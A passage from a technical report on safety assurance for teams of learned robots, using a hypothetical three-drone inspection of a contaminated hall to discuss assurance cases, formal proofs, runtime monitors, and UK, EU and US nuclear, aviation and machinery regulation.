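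Robustness values could also measure the gap between simulation and reality in terms of the property itself. If the margin stays at or above 0.4 m in simulated flights but drops to 0.1 m in real ones, the gap is 0.3 m of separation. This comparison needs only recorded positions, so it would work for a team with learned policies, but ROVER's experiments had one robot at a time.

### Requirements that met the limits of hardware

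Farrell and colleagues describe an autonomous arm for removing debris from space. The arm has to find a suitable point on a piece of debris, grasp the debris there and pull it closer without a collision. The engineers started with an existing system and wrote 20 requirements for it, covering, for example, the camera data, the choice of grasping point, the place of contact and the force. They proved some properties with Dafny, a program verifier, and added runtime monitors.

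They then ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The experiments used a single arm, and neither the proofs nor the monitors were designed for a team.

The same could happen to the drones in the hall. Suppose they must stay within 0.05 m of the centre line of a narrow doorway. Drones with perfect position estimates can do this in a simulator, and a verifier may prove that they always will. If the real drones' position estimates are off by up to 0.05 m, there is no room for steering error. The engineers then have to fit better sensors, widen the permitted corridor or keep the drones out of that doorway, and each change requires a new proof.

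## What must an assurance case show before deployment?

After the engineers have fitted better sensors, repeated the proof and tested the drones in a mock-up, somebody responsible for the contaminated hall must still decide whether the drones may go in. An assurance case supports that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Engineers often call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend such cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste management.

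### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "no two drones come closer than 0.5 m". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a proof, a flight recording or a measurement. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to believe the claim.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents these parts as a diagram. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how the claims below support the claim above. Circles refer to evidence, rounded boxes give context, such as the software version, and ovals hold assumptions. A small diamond marks an unfinished branch. A reviewer starts at the top and checks at each level whether the items below are enough to support the claim.

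In such a diagram, the proof that the estimated distance between any two drones stays at or above 0.7 m is one circle. The proof supports only a claim about the model. Other evidence has to show that the model matches the hall, that the drones run the networks the engineers verified, and that keeping the drones apart addresses the hazards that matter.

### A fragment for the three drones

The top claim could be "Three drones can inspect this hall with acceptable safety." It means little until the context fills in the details. Suppose nobody is in the hall, each flight lasts ten minutes, and the site operator accepts at most one collision in 1,000 flights, because a worker may have to go in and fetch the wreck. Seven subclaims then support the top claim (all the entries are invented):

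| Subclaim | Evidence for it | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards are identified | A hazard analysis by drone engineers and people who know the site | Nobody asked whether the rotors could blow dust into the ventilation |
| The properties are adequate | A list that links every hazard to a property | The properties cover pipes but not hanging cables |
| The proof is sound | The verifier's result, confirmed by a second tool | The drones fly a compressed copy of the verified network |
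| The model is valid in the hall | Braking tests, and position errors measured in the hall's own dust and light | The engineers took the measurements in a clean mock-up |
| Faults are handled | Flights with a deliberately stopped motor, frozen computer or silent radio | Dirty cameras mislead the policies and the monitors alike |
| The operating envelope is enforced | Tests in which the software refuses to launch in strong wind | The wind sensor is by the door, and the draught comes from a broken roof |
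| Changes are controlled | Version records that show which evidence depends on which part | A technician retrains drone B after a bad flight and tells nobody |

Engineers call doubts about an assurance case defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A recording of two drones 0.4 m apart rebuts the claim that they keep their distance. Learning that the tracking system was off during half of the trial flights undercuts the claim, which may still be true, but the flights are now much weaker evidence for it.

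A perfect proof adds little confidence to an assurance case that is weak elsewhere. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the seven subclaims, and their doubts are independent, they should be about 70% sure that all seven are true. Becoming certain of the subclaim that the proof supports would raise this only to about 74%.

Even if all seven subclaims are true, they might not establish the top claim. For example, an outsider could send the drones false position messages, and the table covers this only if the hazard analysis included an attacker. The strategy that joins the subclaims to the top claim therefore needs its own justification.

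The subclaims also depend on one another. If a new camera has a position error of 0.1 m instead of 0.05 m, the drones must keep an estimated distance of 0.8 m instead of 0.7 m, and the monitors must trigger braking at 1.6 m instead of 1.5 m. Replacing the camera therefore requires a new property, a new proof, new measurements and a new test of the fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that a change of camera, firmware, layout or policy could invalidate the evidence about a hazard and require the hazard to be reassessed.

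Software can keep part of an assurance case up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites part of a GSN argument whenever a result from the model checker PRISM changes. In the full design, a claim reopens if a runtime monitor detects a broken assumption or confidence in the claim drops below a threshold. After a change, the software sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. So far the team has implemented only the pre-deployment part, and they still link results from their other model checker by hand.

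The example is a single ground robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down above one radiation level, and above a higher one it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

### A safety case for a robot in a nuclear storage pond

Developers can deal with doubts about a learned component by keeping it out of the safety argument. Anderson and Dennis (2023) do this in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond, where spent fuel lies in water more than 10 m deep. They assume that the robot navigates with a machine-learning image classifier.

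The assurance case's top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. The case supports this claim with a comparison with other ways of doing the job, a hazard analysis, safety requirements, evidence that the design meets them, and compliance with standards. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the case has to justify using an autonomous robot in the first place.

The hazards include splashing from the propellers, a hydrogen explosion at the surface of the pond and a breakdown that prevents the robot's retrieval. Anderson and Dennis work out the argument for one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. They put the resulting radiation dose below 2 millisieverts, and say the same kinds of protection could apply for doses up to 20. They offer two ways to prevent such a collision.

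Method 1 surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The method is crude because the robot can't steer around the obstacle, but it is simple enough that engineers can predict its behavior and calculate how often it fails.

Method 2 adds an ultrasonic or laser sensor with conventional software. The robot takes evasive action if either this sensor or the image classifier detects an obstacle, but the safety claim depends only on the sensor. If the sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, the claim holds even if the classifier misses every obstacle. A separate program chooses the evasive action using written rules, which a model checker can explore. If this program reacts too slowly, a timer can trigger the complete stop used in Method 1.

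Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that Method 1 could be used now. Method 2 cannot be used until programming languages and verification tools are mature enough for nuclear use.

The learned part still affects the risk, because it determines how often the guard has to act:

collisions per mission = times the guard has to act per mission × probability that it fails each time

If the whiskers fail once in 1,000 contacts, a robot that makes one contact per mission has a dangerous collision about once in 1,000 missions. At ten contacts per mission, the rate rises to about once in 100 missions. Anderson and Dennis also warn that a guard that acts too often wears out and tempts operators to ignore or disable it. They therefore want at least a minimal claim about how often the robot will need the guard.

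Much of the case depends on people. The site operator's staff identify the hazards and decide whether the job needs a robot, and independent assessors check the final software and the tests. Barriers outside the robot limit the harm if a collision happens anyway. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and Sellafield Ltd., which runs a large nuclear site, commented on the case, but their comments were not an approval. Several branches of the case contain placeholders because the robot is hypothetical and has no documents to put there.

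### Would a separate guard work for the drones?

Cutting the power makes a floating robot safe, but it makes a drone fall. A guard for drones therefore has to keep them in the air, for example by braking to a hover. This requires working motors, software and position estimates, so the guard's failure rate is much harder to calculate than that of a power cutoff switch.

The drones' monitors also can't easily be independent of the policies. A whisker needs only contact, whereas the monitors calculate distances from camera positions and radio messages, which the policies use too. Suppose the policies bring two drones dangerously close in one flight in 100, and the monitors miss one such case in 100. If these failures were independent, there would be one collision in 10,000 flights. But if dust blinds the cameras in one flight in 1,000, and the drones then collide because the policies and the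 monitors both fail, the rate is about 11 in 10,000, just over the site operator's limit.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes a simple measure of how far a case relies on the learned policy:

coverage = critical hazards with a barrier that works without the policy / all critical hazards

Say the hall has four critical hazards. Braking monitors prevent collisions between drones, a height limit in the flight controller keeps the rotors from stirring up dust, and a net across the entrance keeps the drones inside. The fourth hazard is that a drone lands in the only passage and traps the others. Coverage is then 75%, because the case has to rely on the policies' choice of route to prevent that hazard. Coverage counts the braking monitors as a full barrier even though they share cameras with the policies, so a high score doesn't rule out common causes of failure.

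A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no assurance case for a team with learned policies at a hazardous site. The search didn't cover news reports or company websites, and a site operator may have such a case without publishing it. The nearest result, *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), presents a conceptual framework and a theoretical argument for uses such as search and rescue, not a case for an actual site. It treats the swarm's decision-making as unverified and relies on a safety monitor to keep the drones within bounds. Its target for hazardous operations is a failure probability of one in 10 million. If the swarm's own decisions led to a dangerous failure with probability one in 1,000, the monitor could miss at most one such failure in 10,000 to meet that target. Supporting that figure by testing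 alone would take about 30,000 deliberately caused failures without a miss.

### What six UK bodies expect

On 2 September 2024, representatives of six UK regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers and engineers in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. The bodies cover workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, the environment and aviation. Each body gave a talk on the difficulties and the evidence it expects. Discussion groups then considered four examples: a railway robot, a nuclear inspection robot, a pair of underwater robots and a firefighting drone. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

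The participants expected a case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They also wanted both simulated and physical tests, and evidence that the AI and the safety systems are independent. For the separate sectors, they added:

- Nuclear: the case should limit its safety claims to the parts that are autonomous and explain how the robot handles failures without human help. Hardware should compensate for software errors. Mapping errors also matter because they can lead to missed inspections.
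- Underwater: the case should cover differences between inshore and offshore conditions, and show that performance doesn't decline over repeated tasks.
- Drones: the case should cover unsafe decisions as well as technical failures, and also attacks on the drone's data.

Some of these expectations are in tension. The participants wanted evidence that operators can intervene, but also safety mechanisms that work without human oversight. In the contaminated hall, an operator can cancel the next flight but can't prevent a collision that is 0.3 s away, and if the radio link is lost, the operator can't even call the drones back. The drones' assurance case should therefore rely on the operator only for problems that develop slowly.

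Workshop findings suggest what a reviewer may ask, but they don't show whether the resulting cases work. The report groups the bodies' answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers can't tell a firm requirement from one participant's suggestion. The findings for the underwater example also don't cover conflicts between its two robots, and conflicts between robots would be a central question for the hall.

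### A mine, a pipeline and a nuclear plant

Farrell and colleagues compare actual engineering projects, including the mine drone and the underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables:

| Project | Main evidence | Role of machine learning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine drone | Hazard and risk analysis, laboratory work, simulated mines with people and other obstacles | Not central | Stronger evidence for harsh conditions underground |
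| Underwater vehicle | A GSN argument, verification of the neural networks, analysis of the closed loop, simulation | Neural networks interpret the sonar images | Surroundings that are uncertain and only partly visible |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Model checking of program code, runtime monitoring, simulation | Limited by the industry's requirements | Showing that autonomy is acceptable on a nuclear site |

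The mine-drone engineers also carried out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for common-cause failures. For the drones in the hall, this analysis should identify dirty cameras as a common cause. The underwater project used bowtie diagrams, which put an accident in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers in between. These diagrams make it easy to see a cause with no barrier.

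In the nuclear project, a safety system runs alongside the robot's normal control system and must be physically separate from it. Most of the formal evidence covers software simple enough to check. Similarly, *ACCESS* (2024) includes a formal verification of another underwater vehicle's safety controller in the assurance case.

Farrell and colleagues leave open how to combine results from different methods into one argument, and ask whether the methods verify the same property. In the hall, a prover checks the distance between the drones' estimated positions, while an external tracking system in the mock-up measures the true distance. Both results could appear in the case as "separation verified". A reviewer who overlooks the difference could think that a flight with a true gap of 0.55 m refutes a proof about an estimated gap of 0.7 m, although the two are compatible.

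### The York guidance

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides the assurance of a single learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own evidence.

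AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. A requirement for a pipe detector could be that it misses fewer than one pipe in 1,000. Such a requirement is much harder to write for one drone's policy, because whether turning left causes a collision can depend on which way the other drone turns.

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to policies that learn by trial and error. Their version, AMLAS-RL, checks sequences of actions instead of single answers and treats the simulator as a source of data that needs its own justification. It also adds separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification by an independent team. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the system, so they can't tune the policy to it.

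Their example is one simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones:

| Check | Reached the goal (at least 60%) | Average time in unsafe zones (limit of 20 steps) | Hit the obstacle (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification team's 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
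| Verification team's 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking, with probabilities from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed a separate team's targeted tests, which started it near the obstacle. The developers' own tests had missed this weakness, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to an earlier stage.

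The passes are also less secure than they look. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the true success rate could well be below 60%. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but many missions could exceed that limit even with an average of 15.9 steps. The printed formulas for the model checker also have two labels swapped. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60% of the time and reach the goal at most 10% of the time. The reported results fit the intended formulas, so this is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in a real assurance case would mean proving the wrong property.

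Targeted tests are harder to design for a team than for a single vehicle, where starting near an obstacle covers an obvious danger. For the three drones, testers would have to vary the positions and speeds of all three, which messages go missing, and what the policies have stored in memory. They would also have to repeat these tests on the whole team after engineers retrain any one drone.

York also has guidance for complete systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated in July 2026. According to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems published*, engineers have to consider the system, its environment and all the interactions between them. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method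 for environments that are complex but known. The hall is only partly known, so the engineers would have to survey it first or restrict the drones to the surveyed part. They would also have to treat each drone as part of both the system and the other drones' environment.

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, who include some of the same York researchers, argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. For the hall, ordinary hazard analysis would still find the dust and the hanging cables, but it would need other techniques to find unexpected interactions among the three learned policies.

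### Guidance for swarms

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to swarms, whose group behaviour emerges from many interactions and is not programmed directly. In its example, robots collect, store and return jackets in a public cloakroom. Engineers write requirements for the whole swarm in normal operation, with some faults, and in the worst acceptable case. For instance, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, and a trained person has to monitor between 5 and 20 robots.

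Percentages like these don't suit a small team. One hovering drone is 33% of the three-drone team in the hall. Another requirement covers communication failure in 10% of the swarm, which is less than one drone in a team this size. The engineers would instead have to list each failure case, such as one silent drone, two silent drones, or one silent drone while another has a failed motor.

Some of the thresholds are also too fine to check. One requires that high-impact collisions increase by less than 0.1% when communication fails in 10% of the swarm. If the robots normally have one such collision every two days, measuring a 0.1% change with 95% confidence would take about 15 million days of operation with the fault and as many without it. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would need about 42 years for each condition.

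AERoS does not cover robots that learn. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using AMLAS for the learned parts, but AMLAS starts from requirements for one component. An assurance case for the hall would also need requirements for the team, and assume-guarantee reasoning to connect them to the separate policies. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses requirements from AERoS to study swarm verification, but the 2023 AERoS paper left a complete worked example of the process to future work.

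### Confirmation bias and false precision

People who write assurance cases usually want the system to enter service, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias a natural concern for this reason. A long document can also discourage questions. A reviewer who sees a proof, a table of test results and 200 pages of hazard analysis may not notice that all the test flights took place in clean air.

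Numbers can make this worse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The earlier figure of 70% confidence in the case for the drones came from assigning 95% to each of seven subclaims and multiplying the values together, and the 95% was an opinion. If the reviewers had chosen 90% for each subclaim, the result would have been 48%. If they had overlooked that dust weakens several subclaims at once, neither figure would mean much.

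Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, nevertheless argue that learned components need claims stated as probabilities, because their behaviour is uncertain. Their method for image classifiers takes into account how often each kind of input occurs in use. For the drones, a similar calculation could be

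failure probability = sum over all conditions of (share of flights in that condition × failure probability in it)

The earlier mock-up example was a calculation of this kind, in which thick dust on 5% of missions raised the failure rate from 1% to about 3.5%. If dust were twice as common, the rate would be about 5.9%. A reviewer can see that the result depends mainly on the dust and ask how the engineers measured it. Numbers are useful when a case shows where they come from and how much they change when an assumption is wrong.

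Recording doubts along with the evidence is a remedy for one-sided arguments. *Assurance 2.0* recommends searching systematically for defeaters and suggests adding a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. For example, a second group of engineers could try to show that the drones will spread contamination beyond the hall. This would give them a reason to look for problems the first group had an incentive to overlook, such as a gap under the door. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same approach to advanced AI models, where a case is complete only when its writers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

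Writers also need to record why they dismissed a doubt, as *Defeater Cards* recommends. Suppose the engineers ignore dust on the cameras because the hall was damp when they surveyed it. If they record that reason, and not just that dust is "not significant", a reviewer can reopen the question when the hall dries out in summer.

Engineers can only address doubts that someone has raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which includes part of a case for a small drone's battery, reports that engineers often struggle to find these doubts, or defeaters, systematically, and that the results depend on who does the reviewing. It classifies known types for reviewers to work through. A list drawn from earlier systems may help with batteries and sensors, but it will probably be less useful for robot teams with learned policies, because there are so few earlier cases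 to draw on.

Independent reviewers can catch what the writers miss, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they usually join only occasionally, mostly towards the end, when changes are expensive. If a reviewer first asks about the ventilation after the engineers have finished the proof and the trials, the site operator may be tempted to accept the risk. If the reviewer asks during the hazard analysis, the engineers might be able to fix the problem in an afternoon by covering the vent.

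## What do regulators require of learned robot teams?

Nuclear, aviation and machinery regulators require the operator or manufacturer to show that a site, an aircraft or a machine is safe enough. They do not require a formal proof that a learned policy is safe, although a proof can be part of the evidence. None of them appears to have written rules for teams of robots that learn. As of October 2026, most of the texts that deal directly with machine learning are non-binding proposals, discussion papers or research reports.

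### Nuclear sites

If the contaminated hall is on a British nuclear site, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees its safety. UK nuclear law mostly sets goals for the site operator and leaves the method open. The duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable applies whether a worker, a conventional program or a neural network does the job. In a policy paper, ONR (2024) explains how its approach relates to the UK government's five principles for AI, which include safety, transparency and accountability. The paper creates no new duties.

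In September 2024, ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator may accept a use that the other two reject. All three prefer the simplest technology that will do the job.

Regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. The hardest uses to justify are those where a failure would be serious and nobody can check the outputs in time. The drones choose an action every 0.1 s, which is too fast for anyone to check. They therefore belong in this group if a collision could cause a nuclear safety problem, such as by breaking a pipe full of radioactive liquid, but not if it would only leave a wrecked drone on the floor.

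CNSC, ONR and NRC also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Taken literally, this is too strong, because enough failure-free trial missions can support an upper limit on the failure rate, whatever is inside the network. But for serious hazards, nuclear operators usually need to show much lower rates than a few hundred trials can support. The regulators therefore suggest basing confidence on the system around the network, by limiting what the network can command and backing it up with simpler, independent equipment. In the hall, that means relying more on the braking monitors than on the policies.

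### What ONR has examined so far

ONR's latest work is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a planned use before anyone deploys it. The sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports the results. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

The participants examined networks that look at images:

- One network inspects radiographs of welds. The target is a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence.
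- Another watches drops of radioactive sludge and estimates how runny the sludge is. It should get at least two out of every three drops right, and a person decides how far to fill the waste container.
- A third picks out items for sorting by radioactivity. It currently detects about 80% of them, and a separate gamma detector without AI checks the items it picks.

The sandbox revealed no fundamental reason these uses would conflict with existing regulation. That is encouraging for nuclear robotics in general, but it is little evidence about the drones. Every network in the exercise learned from labelled examples, performed one task and stopped learning before use. ONR excluded reinforcement learning, and no network moved a team of machines.

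Some of the findings apply to the drones anyway. The site operator stays legally accountable even if a contractor supplies the policies, and ONR warns that suppliers may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property. Verifying the trained networks requires their parameters. If the supplier won't share them, the operator has to rely on the supplier's own proof or on a guard that doesn't depend on the networks.

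ONR also allows operators to start with strict controls and loosen them after gaining experience. The operator could begin with one drone at half speed, then add the others once measurements in the hall have confirmed the braking and position errors. Flights with one drone would provide no evidence about how the three policies interact, so adding the second drone would need its own justification.

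The sandbox report does not mention formal proof, but proof fits the way UK nuclear assessors judge software. According to Anderson and Dennis, they look for good control of the development process, known as production excellence, and for independent checks of the finished software on its actual hardware. A proof would suit the independent checks if a second team repeated it on the exact networks loaded onto the drones. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests replacing these two elements with more detailed claims and assurance based on properties, which would suit formal verification even better. The route map is consultants' advice to ONR, not ONR policy.

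Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is early in a first phase that should take one to two years. The first low-integrity systems would follow within about five years, and critical ones within three to ten. Adelard also recommends trying methods on systems with limited control before using them on fully autonomous ones, such as the drones.

Adelard's risk table rates a system with a significant effect on safety as medium risk if monitors can detect the network's failures and high risk if they can't. A drone that reports a believable but wrong position because its camera is dirty is harder to detect than one that spins out of control, and it can cause the same collision.

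### Drones indoors and outdoors

Aviation rules largely don't apply indoors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in its guidance on the EU's drone regulation, Regulation 2019/947, that the rules don't cover flights in closed spaces such as buildings, tanks, caves and mines if the drone is very unlikely to escape. The operator can't assume this exemption applies in a building with a large hole in the roof. The FAA doesn't apply the US drone rules indoors either. A team inside a mine or a reactor building therefore comes under workplace and nuclear law, and no aviation authority approves its aircraft.

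Aviation rules apply to drones flying over an open pit or a disaster zone. In the EU, simple low-risk flights must stay within the pilot's sight. For most other flights, including those with several drones per pilot, the operator needs authorisation from a national aviation authority. Authorisation is usually based on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The assessment places the operation at one of six levels, each with a list of safety objectives. The operator must also justify how many drones one person supervises.

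In the US, Part 107 of the FAA's regulations requires the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight and to fly only one at a time. The FAA can waive both rules, and companies use these waivers to put on drone displays. In August 2025 it proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The proposal would replace the individual pilot with an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, who could oversee several highly automated aircraft. The FAA can change the proposal before adopting a final rule.

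Limits on aircraft per pilot address the pilot's workload and ability to take over. They do little to prevent collisions between aircraft in the same team, which can happen too fast for any supervisor to stop.

EASA is also preparing rules on machine learning itself. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA lists drone manufacturers among those affected by the rulemaking.

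According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). The framework includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Little of it would apply to the drones, because they learned by trial and error and act without human help. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

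Until binding rules exist, developers can use an EASA concept paper that gives guidance on machine learning at the same two levels. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates Issue 02 of the paper to 6 March 2024. In 2023, EASA also published a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on how using proofs to check networks could support the approval of learned components.

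### Ground robots and the AI Act

A manufacturer that sells ground robots in the EU must follow the Machinery Directive of 2006 until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces it. Adler and Klaes explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) why the directive is a poor fit for learned safety functions. The directive requires that software faults not lead to hazardous situations, but the standards that help manufacturers show they meet this requirement assume that people wrote the software line by line.

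The new regulation's list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as machines with such a safety function built in. An independent body must assess anything on the list, so the manufacturer can't simply declare that the product complies.

Suppose a team of wheeled robots learns its own routes through the hall. If a conventional laser scanner stops each robot before it hits anything, the learned policies don't perform the safety function, so this rule doesn't require an outside assessment of them. It may require one if the policies themselves have to prevent collisions. Manufacturers therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep learning out of the safety function, as the nuclear safety case for the storage pond also does.

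The regulation doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" behaviour includes that of a trained network whose parameters are now fixed. The term could cover only behaviour that keeps changing after sale, or it could also cover behaviour learned in training. Neither the lists nor the safety requirements in the regulation settle this, so a careful manufacturer would ask the assessment body early.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as parts of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For drones that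 need EASA's approval, the Act's requirements apply through EASA's rules, not directly.

### Proof, later learning and teams

The table sets out how the main texts treat the three questions that matter most for a learned team:

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Formal proof | Learning after approval | What the assessor looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear safety law | In force | Not required, but usable as evidence | No special rule; the operator must control changes | The whole activity on the site |
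| Joint nuclear paper | Neither requirements nor guidance | Not required | Warns that retraining can introduce new faults | The AI within its wider system |
| EU drone regulation | In force, mostly outdoors | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | The operation as a whole, and each aircraft |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance | Accepted as one possible method | Covers only models frozen before approval | The AI-based system |
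| US Part 107 | In force, outdoors | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Each flight, with one drone per pilot unless the FAA waives the rule |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Unmentioned | Possible within limits that the manufacturer sets and assesses | The machine, or several machines that work as one |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties postponed | Unmentioned | Possible if the provider planned and assessed the changes in advance | The AI system |

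Nuclear specialists are the most sceptical about robots that keep learning after deployment. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) points out that an operator would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe, and calls this "likely to be infeasible in most cases". This is even harder for a team, because the robots would be adapting to one another.

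EU product law is more permissive about changes in a robot's behaviour. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in behaviour, and the robot must not change its own rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider described and assessed at the start. A proof could help define such changes. For example, if a verifier has shown that the drones keep their distance at any speed up to 1 m/s, the proof still holds when their policies adjust their speed below that limit.

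An operator could also freeze the braking monitors, whose proof doesn't depend on the networks, and let the policies learn. A policy that gets worse would trigger the monitors more often, so the operator would need to set a limit on interventions per flight and stop the learning if the drones exceed it.

After deliberate retraining, engineers have to decide how much to check again. ONR says that not every change needs complete revalidation and suggests assessing each change in proportion to its effects. Those effects may be easy to trace for a single image classifier, but in the hall the assessment has to cover all three drones even if the engineers retrain only one.

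Regulators generally assess robots that work together as a group. UK nuclear law covers the whole activity, so an operator using three drones can't submit a separate safety argument for each and ignore what happens when they meet. EU machinery law has long included "assemblies of machinery", and Adler and Klaes give the example of a transport system of mobile robots and ceiling cameras. In aviation, a drone can have its own design approval or class marking, but the operator's authorisation covers how the drones fly together.

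If the robots come from different suppliers, Adler and Klaes propose joining separate assurance cases. Each supplier states what its part guarantees and what it needs from the others, and the manufacturer of the whole system checks that the guarantees meet the needs. This applies assume-guarantee reasoning to documents. For example, the supplier of drone A might guarantee a safe distance only if teammates report their positions every 0.1 s. If drone B reports every 0.2 s, the manufacturer can find the mismatch before the drones fly. It is hard to write down what a learned policy needs from its teammates, since nobody designed those needs explicitly.

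### Military and emergency use

Civil rules exclude most military use. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Civil and military regulation are less separate in the British nuclear sector. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part in ONR's sandbox, and Rolls-Royce Submarines was one of the companies behind the weld inspection example.

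Armed forces have their own rules. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapon systems, though outsiders can rarely examine the resulting evidence. The directive applies only to weapons, so an unarmed military robot team searching a damaged bunker comes under other rules.

The exclusions also affect disaster response. The EU's basic aviation law does not cover aircraft doing search and rescue, firefighting or police work under a member state's control, unless that state chooses to apply it. A fire service and a private company could therefore fly identical drone teams over the same collapsed factory under different rules. Both teams would pose the same collision risk, so a fire service has good reason to prepare an assurance case even if no aviation law requires one.

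### Integrity levels or a case for each use

Safety engineers disagree about whether learned functions should have fixed integrity levels. The standard IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with higher levels for higher risks, and its tables list suitable development measures for each level. This makes assessment predictable. Manufacturers know what to do before they start, face the same requirements as their competitors, and can't avoid a requirement by writing a persuasive argument.

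Adler and Klaes argue that this approach hardly works for machine learning. The tables don't show how effective their measures are, so nobody can choose equally effective ones for a neural network. Common image classifiers also get between one in 10 and one in 1,000 images wrong, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes propose that manufacturers instead choose measures for each system and explain in an assurance case why those measures are enough.

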